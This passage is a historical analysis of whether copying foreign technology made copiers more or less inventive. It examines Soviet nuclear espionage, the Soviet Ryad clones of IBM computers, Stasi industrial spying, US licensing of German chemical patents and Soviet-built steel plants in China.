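In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that the intelligence saved two or three years. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin says the scientists put so much effort into checking and adapting the stolen data that they may have saved no time, although they "surely saved much uncertainty". In *Why spy?* (2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein says he thinks the time saved is hard to measure because the scientists redid the work. He adds that most of the work of making a bomb is producing the plutonium or enriched uranium, and that Soviet engineers had to figure out most of that for themselves.

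Checking a design usually takes less time than inventing one. But a bomb needs both a design and nuclear material, and it can't be built until both are ready. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, but had to postpone it as his engineers struggled to produce plutonium. If Soviet designers could have finished designing their own implosion bomb by August 1949, the stolen design saved no time.

The stolen design may also have saved time by letting the Soviet Union use plutonium, which it could get before enriched uranium. Gordin notes that the Western allies had tried to corner the world's good uranium ore. The poorer ore left to the Soviet Union was adequate for making plutonium, but enriching it would have been slower and more expensive. Holloway says Soviet engineers had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and that if they'd had it sooner, their first bomb would have been a gun-type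 uranium bomb. So without the stolen implosion design, they would have had to wait until at least 1951, which fits his estimate. They might have worked out implosion themselves before then, though.

Certainty that a design would work was valuable in itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new Soviet design had a one-in-three chance of failing its first test, and that a failure would have delayed the bomb by 18 months. Copying a proven bomb would then have saved six months on average and removed the risk of the full 18-month delay.

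Getting the bomb even a little sooner could matter. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but in 1950 he agreed to one. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev think he changed his mind partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to deter the United States. If they are right, a two-year delay in the bomb might have postponed or prevented the Korean War.

### Uranium and labour

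In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium. The American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, had ore from the Belgian Congo. Its head, General Leslie Groves, was too confident when he claimed in December that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. In 1946 the Soviet Union found large deposits in the mountains of its occupation zone in Germany, and Eastern Europe supplied most of the uranium for the early Soviet project.

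More than 600,000 people were involved in the Soviet project in 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites. About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction. That left about 100,000 for the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants, the plutonium works and everything else. Around half the workforce was looking for uranium or digging it up, and stolen drawings could do little to reduce that labour. The government used prisoners to do some of the mining and to put up the building for the plutonium reactor.

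A single find of uranium may have saved the Soviet project a year. In May 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany to see what remained of its nuclear project, and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said this saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor, which started up in December 1946. The claim is second-hand, and the bomb itself may not have come a full year sooner as a result. Even so, a year is substantial next to the two or three years that Holloway credits to all the spying. American troops had removed ten times as much uranium oxide from another part of the future Soviet zone.

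The Soviet Union also took on people who knew how to process the ore. Nikolaus Riehl had been the key figure at the plant near Berlin that produced uranium metal for the German project. After the war he went to the Soviet Union, where he helped set up a plant to make metal for the reactors. He was the only German named a Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest Soviet honour, after the 1949 test.

Western control of uranium delayed the Soviet bomb but could not prevent it, because the Soviet Union found ore once it searched hard enough. Wellerstein writes that the better-informed generals, such as Groves, hoped secrecy would have a similar effect, making a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build.

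### A stolen design that failed

If copying had left the Soviet Union dependent, its next weapon should have needed another stolen design. Soviet designers improved on the 1949 atomic bomb, but that is weak evidence either way because Fuchs had passed on improved American designs in 1948. The hydrogen bomb is a better test. It gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and needs an atomic bomb to set it off.

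Soviet intelligence obtained an early American design for a hydrogen bomb in 1945. The physicist German Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), describes it as a cylinder of liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb to ignite it. A group under Zel'dovich began work on the theory in 1946, and the Soviet version became known as the Tube. Fuchs handed over a more detailed account in March 1948. Soviet leaders took it as a sign of rapid American progress, and in June they ordered the physicist Igor Tamm to form a second group to check Zel'dovich's calculations. Tamm's group was not allowed to see the intelligence.

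Within about four months one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, had thought of a different bomb, the Layer Cake, which alternated layers of uranium and fusion fuel. His colleague Vitaly Ginzburg soon suggested a better fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. The group with the stolen design kept working on the Tube until the end of 1953, when calculations showed that it could never explode. American physicists had learned in 1950 that the ideas behind it were wrong.

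The comparison isn't entirely fair to copying, because Zel'dovich was also working on the atomic bomb for the first few years. But the stolen information clearly misled the people who were allowed to use it.

Secrecy also kept some of the sound information from scientists who could have used it. Fuchs's papers of March 1948 included measurements of how readily deuterium fuses with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. Ginzburg didn't have them, and he assumed a value many tens of times too low when he assessed his lithium fuel. When Khariton asked a year later for Tamm to see the data, two officials objected that this would let "extra" people see intelligence documents. They agreed to send only the numbers, which arrived on 27 April 1949, twelve days after the American journal Physical Review had published similar ones.

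On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested the Layer Cake, which exploded with the force of about 400 kilotons of TNT, some twenty times that of the 1949 bomb. A panel of American scientists under Hans Bethe examined the fallout and decided that the Layer Cake was not a "true" hydrogen bomb, since fusion had supplied no more than a fifth of the energy, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014). The United States had already set off a 10-megaton device, 25 times as powerful, in November 1952. That device weighed 82 tons, whereas a bomber could carry the Layer Cake.

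### Where the decisive idea came from

Soviet designers soon found that they could not make the Layer Cake much more powerful. The solution was a two-stage bomb, in which radiation from an exploding atomic bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had worked this out at Los Alamos by March 1951. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* (1996) dates the Soviet discovery to March or April 1954. On 22 November 1955, the Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb, dropped from an aircraft, that yielded 1.6 megatons.

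Historians accept the Layer Cake as a Soviet invention but disagree about whether the two-stage bomb was one too. Many witnesses had something to gain. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), describes a bitter dispute in Russia over whether scientists or spies deserved the credit for its nuclear weapons. The underlying question was whether Russia could invent for itself or would always have to borrow and steal.

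Fuchs's 1948 papers did contain part of the idea, because they described using radiation to compress a small charge that would ignite the Tube. The Soviet team thought this was too complicated and kept it as a backup that nobody analysed. As late as January 1954, Zel'dovich and Sakharov sketched a two-stage bomb in which hot gas would compress the second stage, and they explicitly ignored the radiation. A few months later they understood that they should use radiation instead.

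Goncharov, who worked in Sakharov's group at the time, thinks the American Bravo test of 1 March 1954, which yielded about 15 megatons, prompted the change. The Soviet physicists could infer that an efficient design existed, and that it had to have two stages, since neither the Tube nor the Layer Cake could be developed further. They went back over everything they knew. In Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, the historian of science Gennady Gorelik reports that Goncharov believed the clue lay in Fuchs's 1948 papers. Gorelik objects that no document shows anyone in the Soviet project noticing in 1954 how far Bravo had outdone the Layer Cake.

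In Gorelik's reconstruction, Sakharov found the answer alone and took it to Zel'dovich, who recognised it from papers he had read six years earlier and filled in some details. Gorelik thinks Sakharov never saw those papers. In his memoirs, Sakharov said he guessed only later that the Tube had come from intelligence, which would be odd if he had read the intelligence himself. However, Goncharov points to a work plan from a June 1949 conference that Sakharov attended, which suggests that he knew the stolen ignition schemes by then. Gorelik and Goncharov could both be right if Sakharov heard the ideas without learning their source.

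Thomas Reed, an American weapons designer, thinks a spy supplied the idea in 1954. He argues that American physicists knew what Fuchs knew and still needed until 1951 to find the design, so Fuchs's papers alone can't explain the Soviet success. Lev Feoktistov, a colleague of Zel'dovich, also thought the idea came too suddenly to be home-grown, and that a few words from a spy might have been enough. But he recalled no drawings or accurate data from abroad. Reed and Danny Stillman named no spy in their book *The Nuclear Express* (2009), and Peter Lerner called it a polemic in a review. At a Harvard panel on the book, the historian Mark Kramer said there was no evidence for such a spy, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How'd the Russians get the H-bomb?* (2009).

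A letter to the Soviet leadership from early November 1955 counts against Reed. In it, Kurchatov, Khariton and others wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had the same principle, but that they probably did, judging by the power of the American tests. Holloway takes this as a sign that no spy had told them. The letter also gives Goncharov some support, since it shows that they drew conclusions from the size of American explosions, though they wrote it more than a year and a half after Bravo. It is harder to rule out that they half-remembered a line from Fuchs, because scientists "often forget where their ideas came from", as the physicist Richard Wilson told the Harvard panel.

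### What the copy changed

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb just over four years after the United States did, and its first two-stage hydrogen bomb three years after the first American one. It was ahead in at least one respect, having ordered industrial production of the lithium fuel in 1950, while the United States did not start building a plant for the necessary form of lithium until May 1952. Goncharov claims in *Thermonuclear Milestones* (1996) that the two countries were level by 1955. He helped to build the 1955 bomb, so he may overstate Soviet progress, but the Soviet Union would not have come so close if it had stopped inventing.

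There is some evidence that copying made Soviet physicists more inventive, although the preceding point does not show it. Sakharov had turned down work on the atomic bomb more than once, and the group that brought him in existed because of Fuchs's 1948 papers. In June 1949 he visited the weapons laboratory and saw the design of the copied atomic bomb. This encouraged his group to concentrate on a spherical Layer Cake squeezed by ordinary explosives, and the 1953 bomb was of this kind. The stolen design therefore had some influence on their own.

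But much of this would probably have happened anyway. In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb, and within four weeks Stalin had approved a full programme. Without Fuchs, Tamm's group might have started about twenty months later. Khariton and Zel'dovich had done original work on chain reactions before there was an American bomb to copy. The theft probably gave the Soviet Union a head start of up to three years but raised its rate of invention only a little, if at all. Some of the head start may have carried over to the hydrogen bomb, which nobody could test without an atomic bomb to set it off.

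The theft also did not make Soviet physicists less inventive, even though their leaders trusted stolen designs enough to copy one and spend years on another. When Sakharov proposed a different design, the Layer Cake, Khariton argued strongly for it, and from 1950 the government funded it alongside the Tube, which was based on the American design. If the government had put all its physicists on the Tube, it would have had no hydrogen bomb to test in 1953.

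## Soviet copies of IBM and DEC computers: does copying displace a country's own designs?

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided that its next general-purpose computers would be clones of an American family, the IBM System/360. It did not hedge as it had with the hydrogen bomb. By the end of 1975, the clones were the only major Soviet computers meant mainly for economic data processing.

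### Soviet computers before the clones

Soviet designers had once been close to the frontier. *What Did the Americans Know?*, a survey of American press coverage, cites a front-page New York Times story from 1955 reporting that a Soviet computer, the BESM, equalled the best American ones. Its designer, Sergei Lebedev, later built the BESM-6, which passed its state tests in 1967. According to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a popular history, the BESM-6 was ten times as fast as any earlier Soviet computer. The world's fastest machines, made by the American firm Control Data, were only a little over twice as fast as the BESM-6.

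Soviet factories could not make many BESM-6 computers. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) counted 32 by the end of 1970, and the factories made only about 350 over two decades. Users could rarely run a BESM-6 at full capacity, because it had too little internal memory, no magnetic disc storage and unreliable tape drives. The CIA report judged the logical design of Soviet computers "rather good" and found the worst problems in mass production and in the help users got afterwards.

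The Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970, while the United States made about 16,000. Programs written for one Soviet model would not run on another. Sometimes they would not run even on another machine of the same model, because workers assembled much of each computer by hand and users altered the circuits during repairs. Factories supplied poor manuals and few programs. The most important model, the Minsk-22, in some ways resembled the IBM 704, a mid-1950s machine. So although the best Soviet computer was close to the state of the art, the typical one was about ten years behind.

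### Why the planners chose IBM

IBM introduced the System/360 in 1964 as a family of large and small machines that could all run the same programs. By 1971 the System/360 had the world's largest collection of software. Soviet planners wanted to use that software, and they wanted a design already proven in mass production.

V. K. Levin, who led the preliminary design of the Soviet family, describes the choice in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. In January 1967 a government commission called for an exact reproduction of the foreign machine's structure, so that the Soviet computers could run its programs. Lebedev's institute, which had led the project until then, was sceptical. Lebedev saw little use for compatibility because he expected large and small computers to solve different kinds of problems.

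Accounts differ on when the Soviet government decided to copy IBM. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision almost exactly ten years earlier. He added that the official Soviet history gave December 1969, when the allied countries agreed to share the work. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, puts the turning point in 1967, when a government resolution made foreign computers part of the national plan. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who later headed the project's lead institute, prefers 1968 in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. Levin says that the final choice of IBM came only at the end of 1969. These dates probably mark different steps in one long decision.

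By 1969 the main alternative to copying IBM was a licence from the British firm ICL or the German firm Siemens. Both charged less than IBM, and an American embargo kept IBM out of the Soviet market anyway. Levin says the Soviet government did not provide the foreign currency for a licence in time. A licence might have included training from the machine's designers, which the Defense Science Board ranked among the most effective ways to transfer technology, and which the clone builders did not have.

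### Building the clones

The Soviet Union shared the work with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland. The six countries called the computer family the Unified System, or Ryad, which means "row" or "series". Soviet plants built the ES-1020, ES-1030 and ES-1050, East Germany built the ES-1040, and Bulgaria supplied disc drives.

According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), the Soviet Union began copying after it secretly acquired an unknown number of IBM System/360 machines in the mid-to-late 1960s. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) reported that documents were more useful than the machines. Some of these documents were proprietary, but ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translations of IBM manuals.

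The developers copied IBM's architecture, the instructions and data formats that programs rely on, but used different circuits. These circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's, so IBM's microcode, the lowest layer of instructions, was practically useless to them. They may have tried it anyway in the first ES-1020s, which failed, and they later wrote their own.

The Soviets copied many of the chips from Texas Instruments, an American firm. The first circuit diagrams for the Soviet 155 series were identical to those of the firm's 7400 series. One transistor in the circuit tended to switch off slowly, which American factories fixed by adding gold to a precise spot on the chip. Soviet factories had trouble producing the copies, and their engineers restored the speed by adding a transistor. From this the CIA inferred that Soviet chip-making was five to seven years behind. The engineers evidently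 understood the circuit well enough to change it, but probably could not control the manufacturing process as finely as the Americans could.

The CIA's director, William Casey, told Congress in 1982 that for 15 years the KGB had recruited about 100 young scientists and engineers a year to seek out Western technology. The first Soviet microprocessor, in 1977, was a copy of Intel's 1974 8080 chip. Soviet engineers could soon obtain the drawings of far more advanced chips, but their factories lacked the equipment to make them, according to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, so more drawings would not have solved the problem.

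Copying from published articles could also mislead Soviet designers. The ES-1050, the most powerful of the early models to reach users, had circuit boards with 12 layers, while American designers seldom used more than four for a similar job. Each extra layer made a faulty board more likely. The chips also ran extremely hot, and some ES-1050s barely worked for long periods after delivery. American articles had praised multilayer boards, and the CIA analysts suspected that Soviet designers had missed the later loss of enthusiasm for them. As with the stolen hydrogen bomb design, the Soviets had adopted an idea that the Americans were already abandoning.

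The software was easy to obtain but slow to adapt. Soviet programmers got versions of IBM's two main operating systems to run on the clones, but they left the commands in English, so some operators had to work with dictionaries. Western experts judged that the adaptation took about as long as IBM had needed to write the originals. Young programmers disliked the tedious translation work, and reading about large software systems did not teach them how to test one. By 1980 Soviet programmers had made no significant improvements to IBM's software. The CIA blamed this partly on a shortage of good programmers and partly on an incomplete understanding of why IBM had structured the software as it had. People who expect copying to lock in dependence would predict this incomplete understanding.

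The clones were only partly compatible with IBM software. An East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian attempts to run an IBM program on an ES-1020 failed. Many IBM programs also needed more memory than the clones had.

### How the lag changed

The Soviet Union and its allies also cloned minicomputers, the smaller machines used in laboratories and factories. Their SM-4 followed the design of the PDP-11, made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). JPRS's *USSR Report Cybernetics, Computers and Automation Technology*, a translation of Soviet material, dates the start of the minicomputer programme to 1974.

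| Western original | First produced | Copy | Produced | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 | 1964–65 | ES-1020 and ES-1030 | late 1972 | 7–8 years |
| IBM System/370 | 1970–71 | Soviet machines of the second Ryad series | shipping by late 1979 | 8–9 years |
| DEC PDP-11 | 1970 | SM-4 | after 1974 | more than 4 years |
| Intel 8080 chip | 1974 | first Soviet microprocessor | 1977 | 3 years |

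The second series of mainframes took at least as long to copy as the first. The Soviet machines shipped in late 1979 lacked the main new feature the series took from IBM, virtual memory, which lets a program use disc storage almost as if it were internal memory.

The Soviet bloc's lag in mainframes certainly did not shrink after the mid-1970s, and it probably grew. In 1980 the CIA estimated that the bloc had been about seven years behind in the mid-1970s. It forecast that the bloc would still be using machines like those of the early 1970s in the late 1980s, which implies a lag of about 15 years. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman 1989) cites estimates from 1985 of 10 to 15 years. These figures are rough, and any increase was smaller than a comparison of 7 with 15 suggests. In 1977 the CIA had put the mid-1970s lag at roughly 10 years, and its 1980 forecast was about computers in use, which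 are older than the newest models.

Soviet engineers adopted single design ideas much faster than they copied whole machines. The ES-1033, a Soviet model of the mid-1970s, connected its internal units through a shared channel only a couple of years after Western makers of IBM-compatible computers did. Most of the delay in copying whole machines therefore came from turning a known design into a working product.

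The CIA found that the second series was meant to follow IBM more closely than the first, which suggests that copying was not teaching the bloc to design its own machines. Users' programs and training now tied the designers to IBM's architecture. IBM was also moving parts of its operating system into secret microcode, and the analysts expected the bloc to respond by spying on IBM, which is some of the clearest evidence that copying was creating a need for more copying.

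### What the clones delivered

A senior planning official hinted in 1971 that 12,000 to 15,000 Ryads would be available over the next five years, but the bloc made about 1,700. Soviet production did rise, from 10 Ryads in 1971 to about 700 in 1975, nearly as many as all the computers the country made in 1970. By some counts, the bloc and its successor states eventually produced more than 15,000 Ryads.

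Early machines usually had about a quarter of the planned memory. The ES-1020 and ES-1030 were unreliable, with components that overheated and disc drives that let in dust. Some ES-1020 and ES-1022 installations also reportedly had fires, possibly because of the circuit board material.

The East German ES-1040 was much better. An American computer manufacturer that examined one reportedly found it highly reliable, and it was somewhat faster than the nearest IBM model. The East Germans put at least 7,000 person-years into it before they had production prototypes. In 1977 the CIA thought they had tried to copy IBM's parts and layout as well as its architecture. But the CIA's 1980 report described a circuit board that did not appear to come from any Western design, and a method of handling instructions that no comparable Western machine seemed to use. The ES-1040 was therefore the most compatible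 clone and also one of the most original in its internal design. Engineers who copied an architecture still had plenty to invent, if their factories could build it.

### Did copying displace better machines?

Cappiello argues that the Soviet government abandoned much of its own designers' original work and made Soviet computing dependent on Western innovation. For example, engineers in Minsk wanted to build their own family of small and medium computers with integrated circuits, but never did. Engineers in Yerevan had completed the Nairi-3, the first Soviet computer of the integrated-circuit generation, but after 1975 they replaced it with the Nairi-4, which had a structure much like the PDP-11's. Soviet pressure to join the Ryad programme also reduced Poland's chances of selling its neighbours the Odra, a successful line of computers built under a British licence.

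Cappiello also quotes Mikhail Sulim, the ministry official who started the Ryad project, as saying that of two possible paths "we chose the wrong one". The path he preferred may have been a foreign partnership rather than Soviet designs, because according to Levin, he had been more interested in working with French companies.

The clones also made up only about 17% of the value of Soviet computer production in 1975. Military and industrial programmes accounted for much of the rest, though not all of their designs were original. The CIA believed that the M-6000, a widely made industrial minicomputer, was a copy of a Hewlett-Packard machine.

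Defenders of the decision think it rescued a disorganised industry. Before it, 26 institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and related equipment, and more than 30 plants were making them. Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, credits the clones with bringing in international standards for tapes and discs, and says they made it possible to solve many problems in parallel rather than one after another. He also says nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously attempting a comparable set of system programs. He rejects the charge of direct copying because Soviet engineers designed the circuits themselves. Levin helped run the project and is defending his own work, but he concedes that the machines' reliability "left much to be desired" and that work on faster computers suffered.

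Computers of Soviet design would have depended on the same factories as the copies. When the Carter administration blocked the sale of a powerful American computer to Moscow, Time reported that American engineers could fit 10,000 to 50,000 components on a chip, while Soviet engineers had managed no more than 500 to 2,000. Few integrated circuits were available for the Ryads before 1974, and the military had first choice of the good ones. A different architecture would not have changed this, and it would not have given factories a reason to look after their customers, since the state rewarded factories for meeting output targets.

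Supercomputers give a rough idea of what would have happened without the clones, because the Soviet Union kept working on its own supercomputer designs. In the late 1960s the BESM-6 was within a factor of about two of the world's fastest machines. Its planned successor, the BESM-10, was late when Time wrote about it. A later CIA report predicted no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, at least nine years after the first American commercial one. The Soviet Union's own designs therefore fell behind by about as many years as the clones did. One objection is that the Ryad programme had taken engineers and factories away from supercomputers. Levin partly agrees, saying that the problems of mass production often pushed high-performance machines aside.

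Western firms also cloned IBM's computers without falling behind. Amdahl, an American company, did well by selling cheaper machines that ran IBM's software. Przhijalkovskiy notes that by 1984 its computers used a type of large customisable chip found in IBM's biggest models. Soviet industry had still not mass-produced such chips by the end of the third Ryad series. Amdahl had to win customers from IBM and could draw on the American chip industry, whereas the Ryad plants faced no such competition and lacked the chips they needed.

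The clones displaced Soviet designs for general-purpose computers and tied the country to IBM's later changes. But the machines they displaced would probably have stayed well behind too, and would have run less software. Copying probably made the Soviet Union somewhat less inventive in designing computers and writing system software. It probably doesn't explain most of the lag, because poor chip factories and weak incentives would have held back any design. Licensing a British or French computer might have been better than either cloning or using a Soviet design, because a licence could have brought training in manufacturing.

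### The end of the Unified System

Levin says the Ryads could not handle many people working at once through separate terminals reasonably well until 1985–87, when personal computers were already making such systems less important. Soviet industry copied personal computers as well, and its Agat was a version of the American Apple. According to Wellman, a Soviet trade organisation quoted a visiting American $17,000 for an Agat in 1984, about ten times the price of an Apple. The factories later gave up mass-producing it because of its cost and poor quality. At the end of 1987 the United States had more than 38 million computers in use, while Soviet planners were aiming to make tens of thousands a year.

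After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the Unified System lost the closed market that had sustained it, and customers could increasingly buy foreign computers instead of copies. Production ended in 1998.

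## Measured effects: East German espionage, seized German patents and Soviet-built plants in China

We can't observe how Soviet computing would have developed without the clones, so estimates of the harm they did rest on judgement. Economists have had better evidence in three other cases, where they could compare many industries, fields of invention or factories, some of which received far more foreign technology than others. They could use those that received little to estimate how the rest would have done without it.

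The comparisons help separate a one-time rise in the copier's technology (a level gain) from the lasting rise in its rate of invention that compounding requires (a growth gain).

### The Stasi's files

The foreign intelligence service of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept a database of the technical information its informants in the West sent back. The database, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, lists 189,725 items received between 1968 and 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

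In a 2017 working paper of the same title, Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to sort the items into 16 industries and divided each industry's count by its output. They checked whether an industry that had received unusually many items over three years became more productive relative to its West German counterpart over the next three. They allowed for patenting in both countries and for how far behind the industry already was. Roughly doubling the average flow of items raised an industry's productivity, relative to West Germany's, by about 7%.

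The Stasi may have sent spies into industries that East Germany expected to improve anyway. To guard against this, Glitz and Meyersson looked at information from informants who were already in place in 1970, since the Stasi could not have chosen them with the industrial plans of the 1980s in mind. They also looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, many probably because they retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than their main method. In addition, none of the 18 other developed countries they checked, which had no access to the Stasi's material, gained on West Germany in the industries where the Stasi was collecting most. This makes it unlikely that the spies had been drawn to industries where West Germany was slowing down.

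Most of the material the Stasi received was probably useless. The Stasi graded what it received from 1980, and only 2.8% of the graded items earned the top mark, "very valuable". These items had by far the largest effect on productivity, while those graded "valuable" or average had no detectable effect. The grades are only a rough guide, because items graded as low value also seemed to raise productivity slightly.

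Spying helped most in industries where East German productivity was already close to West German levels. An extra item of intelligence had about twelve times as much effect in the closest quarter of cases as in the most distant quarter, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to absorptive capacity. But East Germany matched West German productivity only in food and tobacco, in coking and petroleum, and in energy and water supply, so these three industries probably make up most of the closest quarter. The result may therefore be weak evidence about advanced technology.

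### What the spying displaced

Glitz and Meyersson also found that spying displaced open research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The increase in spying that raised relative productivity by 7% cut patent applications by an amount equal to about half the East German average. This estimate is uncertain because it compares only 16 industries. The fall in patents may also exaggerate the fall in research, since an engineer who adapts a stolen design has less to patent. In their simulation, the lost research cancelled about a quarter of what spying added to productivity.

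The gains also faded. In the 2017 estimates, about half of any rise in an East German industry's productivity had disappeared three years later, as one would expect of a one-time gain in the level of productivity rather than in its growth rate. East Germany had to keep spying to keep its position, and its collection grew steadily after 1979, reaching 15,658 items in 1988.

Spying closed only a small part of the productivity gap between East and West German industry. According to the 2017 figures, East German industry had about 35% of West German productivity in 1989 and would have had about 33% without the spying. The published estimate of 13.3% is about twice the estimate behind those figures, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

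Spying could still have been a good investment. The 2017 paper values the extra output in 1988 at 4.6 billion euros. The foreign intelligence service's last head put its yearly operating budget at about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. That budget excludes the laboratories and factories needed to use the material, but the benefit would exceed the true cost even if that cost were many times the budget.

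### The megabit chip

About two-thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could match to an industry concerned computers and electronics. East Germany's leaders had decided in the 1970s to make the country a world leader in computer technology, and they put a lot of money into microchips. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The Stasi had opened a branch office inside the company to handle such requests. In May 1988 a source codenamed Zelter delivered information on making dense circuits. Another source, Joker, obtained the technology for the chip that September, nearly two years after Biermann's request.

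The historian Kristie Macrakis, who has written about the Stasi, considers its technical spying a failure in the end, because science needs openness and spying needs secrecy, and because East Germany's own research suffered as it spent more on stealing. There were early successes, such as reverse engineering the IBM 360. But according to a news report quoted by OODA Loop, a technology and security site, she thinks the approach stalled in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the country turned to advanced computing and the megabit chip.

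The productivity figures for electronics fit her account of a country that never took the lead. In the 2017 estimates, East German productivity in electronics fell from about 21% of the West German level in 1972 to 19% in 1989, and would have fallen to 15% without the spying.

Glitz and Meyersson nevertheless call the programme a success, and they disagree with Macrakis partly because they measure something else. Their method compares industries with one another, so it cannot detect harm that spying did to all of them equally, such as a habit of secrecy among scientists. It may also count some harm as a benefit, because if the chip programme took money from textiles and machine-building, those industries would have fallen behind and made electronics look better by comparison. Macrakis can consider such costs, but she cannot measure what East German electronics would have achieved without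 the Stasi. In the news report, Meyersson himself described spying as a way to keep up, "not a strategy to become a world leader."

### German patents in American hands

After the First World War, the US government let American firms use German-owned chemical patents without the owners' consent, under the Trading with the Enemy Act. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) studied nearly 130,000 chemical inventions and estimated that this licensing raised American invention by 20%.

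The method compares the change in invention in fields where firms received licences with the change in fields where they did not. Suppose, hypothetically, that American patents rose from 100 to 150 a year in the licensed fields and from 100 to 125 in the others. The licensed fields would presumably have reached 125 without licences, so the licences account for the other 25 patents, a 20% increase over 125.

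American chemists could already read the German patents, which were public. The licences added permission to make the products. The extra inventions probably came from the practice American firms gained in making these products, or from the freedom to build on German ideas without risking a lawsuit. Either way, the Americans benefited from using technology they already had on paper.

This is the most direct evidence in the three cases that copying can make the copier more inventive, because Moser and Voena counted inventions instead of inferring them from output. But patent counts give a trivial improvement the same weight as a new class of drugs. The war had also interrupted German supplies, which gave Americans a reason to invent substitutes. If the interruption was worst in the fields that were later licensed, some of the 20% increase came from the interruption rather than the licensing.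 The estimate is also an average over the years after licensing, so a short burst of patents could produce the same figure as a slow, lasting rise.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the same American licensing was also associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. They think the true effect may have been larger, because wartime needs had led the United States to license patents in fields that were doing comparatively badly. German firms may have worked harder once they had American competitors. The licensing may therefore have made American firms more inventive without narrowing their gap with German firms.

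### Soviet furnaces with and without teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to build copies of its factories in China. The programme, called the 156 Projects, cost the equivalent of 45% of China's 1949 GDP. Each factory was supposed to receive modern Soviet machinery and blueprints, along with Soviet experts who would stay for about three years to train its engineers, supervisors and technicians. But Soviet suppliers fell behind, fires and railway accidents destroyed equipment, and translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. In July 1960, as relations between the two governments collapsed, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped sending machinery.

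In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) followed the programme's 304 steel plants for four decades. When Soviet help ended, 98 plants had received both equipment and training, 91 had received only equipment, and 115 had received neither and were still using old Chinese machinery.

Three of the plants were meant to be copies of the same Soviet blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnace for Taiyuan burned before it left the Soviet Union and was never replaced. Baotou and Tangshan got their furnaces, but the experts had time to train only the workers at Baotou. An American specialist named Clark, who visited in the early 1960s, found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan he found workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and a lot of scrap.

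After seven years, plants that had received Soviet machinery but no training produced 12% more steel than plants that had received neither. The advantage then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant.

The trained plants produced 7.9% more than the equipment-only plants after two years, 19.1% more after 20 and 48.7% more after 40. The gap widened by about 0.5% a year between the second year and the twentieth, and by about 1.1% a year over the next two decades. A one-time improvement in working methods could explain the early lead, but it can hardly explain a gap that was still widening in the 1990s. The trained plants were evidently better prepared to take advantage when China began to open to foreign trade in 1978.

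The training taught people to run the machines and improve on them. Soviet experts showed the Chinese how to test molten iron in two minutes instead of 50, so workers could correct a batch while making it. The experts also encouraged plants to set up research laboratories. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with other countries, the trained plants developed their own version of a new process that blows oxygen through molten iron. They also replaced their ageing Soviet equipment with continuous casting, which turns molten metal directly into slabs. The equipment-only plants were no more likely to adopt either technique than plants that received nothing from the Soviet Union.

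After 1978, the trained plants bought 17.2% less Western machinery than the equipment-only plants to replace existing machines, but 20.4% more to expand their stock. The equipment-only plants therefore fit the definition of locked-in dependence fairly well, since they needed more foreign machines once the first ones wore out or became obsolete. The trained plants' suppliers and customers also became more productive, while those of the equipment-only plants did not.

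These results depend on the three groups having been alike before the Soviet transfers. Giorcelli and Li found no significant differences between them in size, output, productivity, location or earlier growth. They also argue that officials could not easily have steered help to the best plants, because the machines and the experts' training were specific to one Soviet original. The plants reported their own output, and managers in a planned economy had reason to exaggerate. But inspectors from the industry checked the reports, and customers could compare them with the steel they received.

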